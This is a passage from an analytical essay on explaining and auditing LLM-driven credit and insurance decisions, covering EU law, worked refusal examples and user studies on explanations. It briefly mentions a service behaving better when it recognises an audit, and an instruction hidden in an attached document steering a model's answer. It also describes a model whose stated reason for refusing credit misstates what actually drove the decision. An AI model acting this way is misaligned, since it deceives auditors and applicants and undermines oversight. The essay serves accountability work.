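If there had been no disagreements, the conclusion would be more limited. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 pairs without a disagreement, the name could still change up to about 0.3% of decisions, and that limit applies only to applications like those in the test. The limit would also be invalid if the service recognised the audit and behaved better during it.

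Another advantage of black-box tests is that they examine the service people actually use. An inspector who studies only the weights could miss a discriminatory instruction in the bank's system prompt. An inspector investigating a credit refusal may therefore benefit most from extra access to the bank's prompts, logs and written policies.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate general-purpose models. It can do so to check a provider's compliance with the Act when a request for information has not been enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. The Commission may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention model weights, but this phrase seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can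 also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not amend Article 92.

This power goes well beyond what a caller can do, but it concerns the general-purpose model rather than any particular refusal. Two other powers apply more directly to the bank. The GDPR lets data-protection authorities obtain all the information they need from the controller, normally the bank, and from any processor handling personal data for it, which may include the model's provider. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether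 an infringement has occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system.

### One credit refusal

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns €2,400 a month, would owe €1,050 a month in debt payments including the new loan, and has been in her job for five months. The bank's written rule is to decline anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. Hers would be 44%. A hosted model drafts a letter saying, "We cannot offer you a loan because your debt payments are too high for your income."

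The letter could be produced in two ways. In one, a short program applies the rule and the model only writes the letter. In the other, the model receives the application and the written rule, makes the decision and drafts the letter, which an officer signs. The applicant would receive the same wording either way.

| Explanation | If the program decides | If the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Token heat map of the letter | Which parts of the application shaped the wording | Influences on the wording and the decision, mixed together |
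| Global surrogate | An approximation of a rule that the bank already has | How the model treats applicants in general |
| The bank's rule | Why the program refused her, and what would have changed the result | What the bank wanted the model to do |

The heat map would probably highlight "€1,050" in either arrangement, because the letter discusses her debts. An inspector therefore can't use it to determine who made the decision, and it would look more reliable than it is because it matches the letter and the bank's policy.

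To find out what drove the model's decision, the bank has to score the decision alone. It sends each version of the application 50 times and counts the refusals:

| Version | Refusals in 50 calls |
|---|---|
| Original application | 46 |
| Debt payments of €900 instead of €1,050 | 44 |
| Five years in the job instead of five months | 9 |

At €900 her payments would be 37.5% of income, which satisfies the bank's rule, yet the model still refuses almost as often. A longer time in the job reverses most of the refusals. The letter gave a reason that the bank's policy supports, but the model's decision depended mainly on her time in the job, which the policy doesn't mention.

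Under the GDPR, the bank would have to explain the procedure it actually applied, so it should tell her that her time in the job was a reason for the refusal. An American lender with the same results should give "length of employment" as a principal reason. Another reason on the sample form, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", would match the written policy but misstate the cause. A refusal can be wrong even when the explanation is accurate, and here the explanation gives her good grounds to contest the decision.

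The original application also received four approvals. With a luckier random draw, the applicant would have got the same loan, and no fact about her explains the difference. A bank that reports only the reasons leaves out the role of chance, which she could reasonably want to know about.

A global surrogate would be more useful to the bank's supervisor. Suppose the bank invents 5,000 applications and fits a formula that matches the model's decisions 93% of the time. If the formula shows that less than a year in a job cuts the odds of approval by 80%, the supervisor learns that the model systematically departs from the policy. The formula cannot establish why this applicant was refused, because her case may be among the 7% where it doesn't match the model's decision.

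If the program makes the decision, the bank can work out the explanation without calling the model. The payment limit on an income of €2,400 is €960, so the applicant would have passed with payments €90 lower or an income €225 higher. The CJEU thought this kind of information could be sufficient. The bank then only needs to check that the letter gives the program's reason and no other.

The model can still affect the result if it also reads her documents. If her payslip shows €2,700 and the model records €2,400, the program will apply the rule correctly to the wrong figure and refuse her. At €2,700, her debt payments would be 39% of her income, and she would pass. Explaining the rule would not reveal this mistake. The CJEU treated the accuracy of personal data as a separate matter, covered by a person's general right to see the data held about them. The simplest safeguard is for the letter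 to state the income the bank used.

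## Uses and limits for end users

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to assess travel claims. A traveller claims €600 for a laptop stolen from her hotel room. The model recommends refusal, and a claims handler reads the recommendation and decides. The traveller and the handler might both want an explanation, but they need to know different things.

The handler needs to know whether the model's answer is correct so that she can decide whether to rely on it. The traveller needs to know which facts about her counted, whether the insurer has them right, and what would have led to a different result. The law entitles some people in her position to part of this information. Attribution is closer to what the traveller needs than to what the handler needs, because an answer can depend on the right sentences and still be wrong. It can help the handler more narrowly, by showing when an answer depended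 on something irrelevant, such as an instruction hidden in an attached document.

### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

A useful explanation should make people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations do this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's replies included an explanation, some included three clickable sources, and some had both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, which gave supporting details for the answer but didn't describe how a model had reached it.

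| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column averages the participants' accuracy on the two kinds of reply.)

Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Adding explanations increased agreement with both. The 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that explanations helped anyone spot a mistake. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, but adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction.

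Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that imply a share of about half. However, only three questions produced contradictions, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

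Readers can also question the model further. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling the model it was wrong. They changed their answers in only three of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

The value of sources seems to depend on the question. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports that sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation on factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored them on subjective ones. Participants' trust did not always match the quality of the answer, and some overlooked explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

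Researchers include many wrong answers in these experiments to see whether people catch them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares reasoning traces, summaries, and arguments for and against an answer, and shows each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. A claims handler whose assistant is usually right may check even less often than these participants did.

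### Highlights that reassure and highlights that warn

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and the places where the answer used them. The interface displayed the marks as coloured highlights. The model chose these highlights itself, so they are self-explanations rather than attribution scores.

In the user study, 63 students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes per question. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. Students with highlights accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% without. But they also accepted 45.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 27.8%.

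Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If that share is a, highlights increase the number of correct judgments only when

5.7 × a > 17.4 × (1 − a)

which means that a must exceed about 75%. Nguyen and colleagues expect a net benefit in practice because models are usually right. But if accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to about 94%. The benefit is also less certain than the harm. If the paper's error ranges are standard deviations across students in two equal groups, the gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error, while the loss on wrong answers is more than twice its standard error.

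Highlights can also warn readers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice with uncertain tokens highlighted, some saw a disclaimer, some received guidance without a direct answer, and a control group saw the plain advice.

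These three measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. Highlighting had the least effect and worsened participants' opinions of the advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow GPT-4o, and only on the logic questions. A model can be uncertain about a token because several wordings would do equally well, and Bo and colleagues point out that readers have to know this to interpret the highlighting colours. Many of the newest hosted models also withhold the log-probabilities that highlighting needs.

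### Explanations that look faithful

People who judge heat maps by eye may prefer one that does worse in tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, showing them pairs of heat maps for the same news summary and asking which better explained how the model had generated the summary. One map in each pair used BERTScore as its scalarizer, and the other used log-probability.

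| Attribution method | Chose BERTScore | Chose log-probability | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | 54.5% | 35.2% | 10.2% |
| L-SHAP | 60.2% | 34.1% | 5.7% |

The automated tests had not favoured BERTScore. Maps that used log-probability did well whichever scalarizer was used to grade them. The survey and test results also differed on PartitionSHAP. L-SHAP had clearly beaten it in the removal test on the same model and news collection, but the practitioners tended to consider PartitionSHAP the more faithful of the two. Their preference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

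One possible reason is that people look for words that the article and the summary share, and trust a map that highlights them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may sometimes work as well as full access. The survey supports this only weakly because, as they acknowledge, it measured participants' perceptions.

People's sense of how well they understand a model is not a reliable measure of their understanding. In Boyle and colleagues' study of CafGa, participants without machine-learning experience struggled more with the tool than experienced participants did, but rated it higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8 out of 7). The survey did not test whether their understanding had improved.

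### How people misread a heat map

Suppose the insurer removes each sentence of the traveller's claim in turn, calls the model 20 times for each version, and colours the sentence a darker red the more the number of refusals falls. The model refuses the original claim 18 times. "I reported the theft to the police on Thursday" is dark red, because removing it leaves four refusals. "The receipt is in my husband's name" is a lighter red, because removing it leaves eight. "I noticed on Monday evening that the laptop was gone" is almost white, because removing it leaves 17.

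The handler would probably conclude that the traveller had gone to the police too late. To check, the insurer changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday". The model still produces 17 refusals, so the date was not the reason for them. Removing the whole sentence usually changes the reply from a refusal to a request for a police report, so the sentence would be the darkest red whichever day it named. The insurer then changes the name on the receipt to the traveller's, and refusals fall to three.

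A dark colour is also not evidence that a sentence is true. If the insurer's software had misread the name on the receipt, the map would look the same. A handler who takes the colour as confirmation could approve a refusal that rests on a scanning error.

The traveller might also think she should change a sentence marked in red. She can't change the name on an old receipt, and omitting it from her next claim could amount to concealing a relevant fact. She may have other proof that she owns the laptop, but the map doesn't show whether the model would accept it.

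Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people read too much into an explanation. Their 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. One display, a bar chart, showed how important each factor was to a simple model of health risk. Participants judged statements about it as true, false or impossible to infer.

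When the chart contained the answer, such as which factor mattered most, 68% judged the statement correctly. Another statement was that increasing a person's body-mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The bars showed how much each factor mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk, so the correct response was "cannot infer". The paper's regression coefficients imply that only about 20% chose it, fewer than the third expected from guessing. People who misread the chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

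The chart was perfectly faithful to the model, so a better attribution method would not have prevented these mistakes. However, the chart described a whole model rather than one generated answer. A heat map of a prompt usually shows whether each unit raised or lowered the score, which might prevent this error but not the others.

The strength of the colour can mislead too. Participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) complained that inconsistent scaling in SHAP plots had misled them, because the bars were long even when every contribution was small. A heat map has the same fault if the software always gives the highest score the darkest red. A claim in which no sentence changed the refusal rate by more than five points would then look as clear-cut as the laptop claim. A fixed scale, with the number of refusals printed beside each sentence, avoids this.

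### Saying what would have changed the answer

A *counterfactual statement* describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For the laptop claim, it might be "If the receipt had been in your name, the model would probably have recommended payment."

| | Heat map | Counterfactual statement |
|---|---|---|
| What the traveller learns | The receipt sentence affected the reply | A receipt in her own name would probably have reversed it |
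| What she can check | Whether the sentence is accurate | Whether the name is accurate, and whether the result changes if the insurer reruns the claim |
| What she can contest | The sentence, if it is wrong | The name, if it is wrong, or the use of the name as a test of ownership |
| What remains unknown | Which change to the sentence would have helped | Which other changes would have worked |

The counterfactual gives the traveller more grounds for a challenge, but people can misread it. In Xuan and colleagues' study, only 53% of participants correctly judged what a counterfactual statement showed. When asked about something it left out, such as how important the listed factors were, 39% recognised that they could not infer it. That was significantly better than for the bar chart, but still close to guessing. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart.

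The insurer should make such a statement only after sending the changed claim to the model several times and comparing the replies with those to the original claim. A fall from 18 refusals to three supports the word "probably", provided the other 17 replies recommended payment rather than asking a question. If refusals fell only to 12, the insurer could say that refusal would have been less likely, but not that the answer would have been different.

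The wording of an explanation has to match the edit it describes. "Without the sentence about the police, the answer would have been different" is true of the laptop claim, but the traveller would conclude that going to the police had counted against her. An explanation based on replacing one fact with another is usually safer for her than one based on deleting a sentence. A developer looking for a fault in the prompt may still find the deletion useful.

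The statement must also distinguish the model's recommendation from the handler's decision, since she may have refused the claim for a reason of her own. Unless the insurer knows that she would have followed a recommendation to pay, it can say only that the recommendation would have changed.

An insurer can also give an accurate counterfactual and omit a more serious one. Suppose that changing the traveller's nationality reverses the recommendation too. If the insurer mentions only the receipt, she never learns that she may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. Before choosing which result to report, the insurer should therefore test whether facts that ought not to matter change the recommendation.

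Finally, a statement that a claim would have been approved with a different receipt does not guarantee approval later. If the traveller finds a receipt in her own name and claims again, her claim might be rejected under a newer model for another reason. If the insurer wants her to rely on the statement, it has to commit to accepting that receipt regardless of the model's output.
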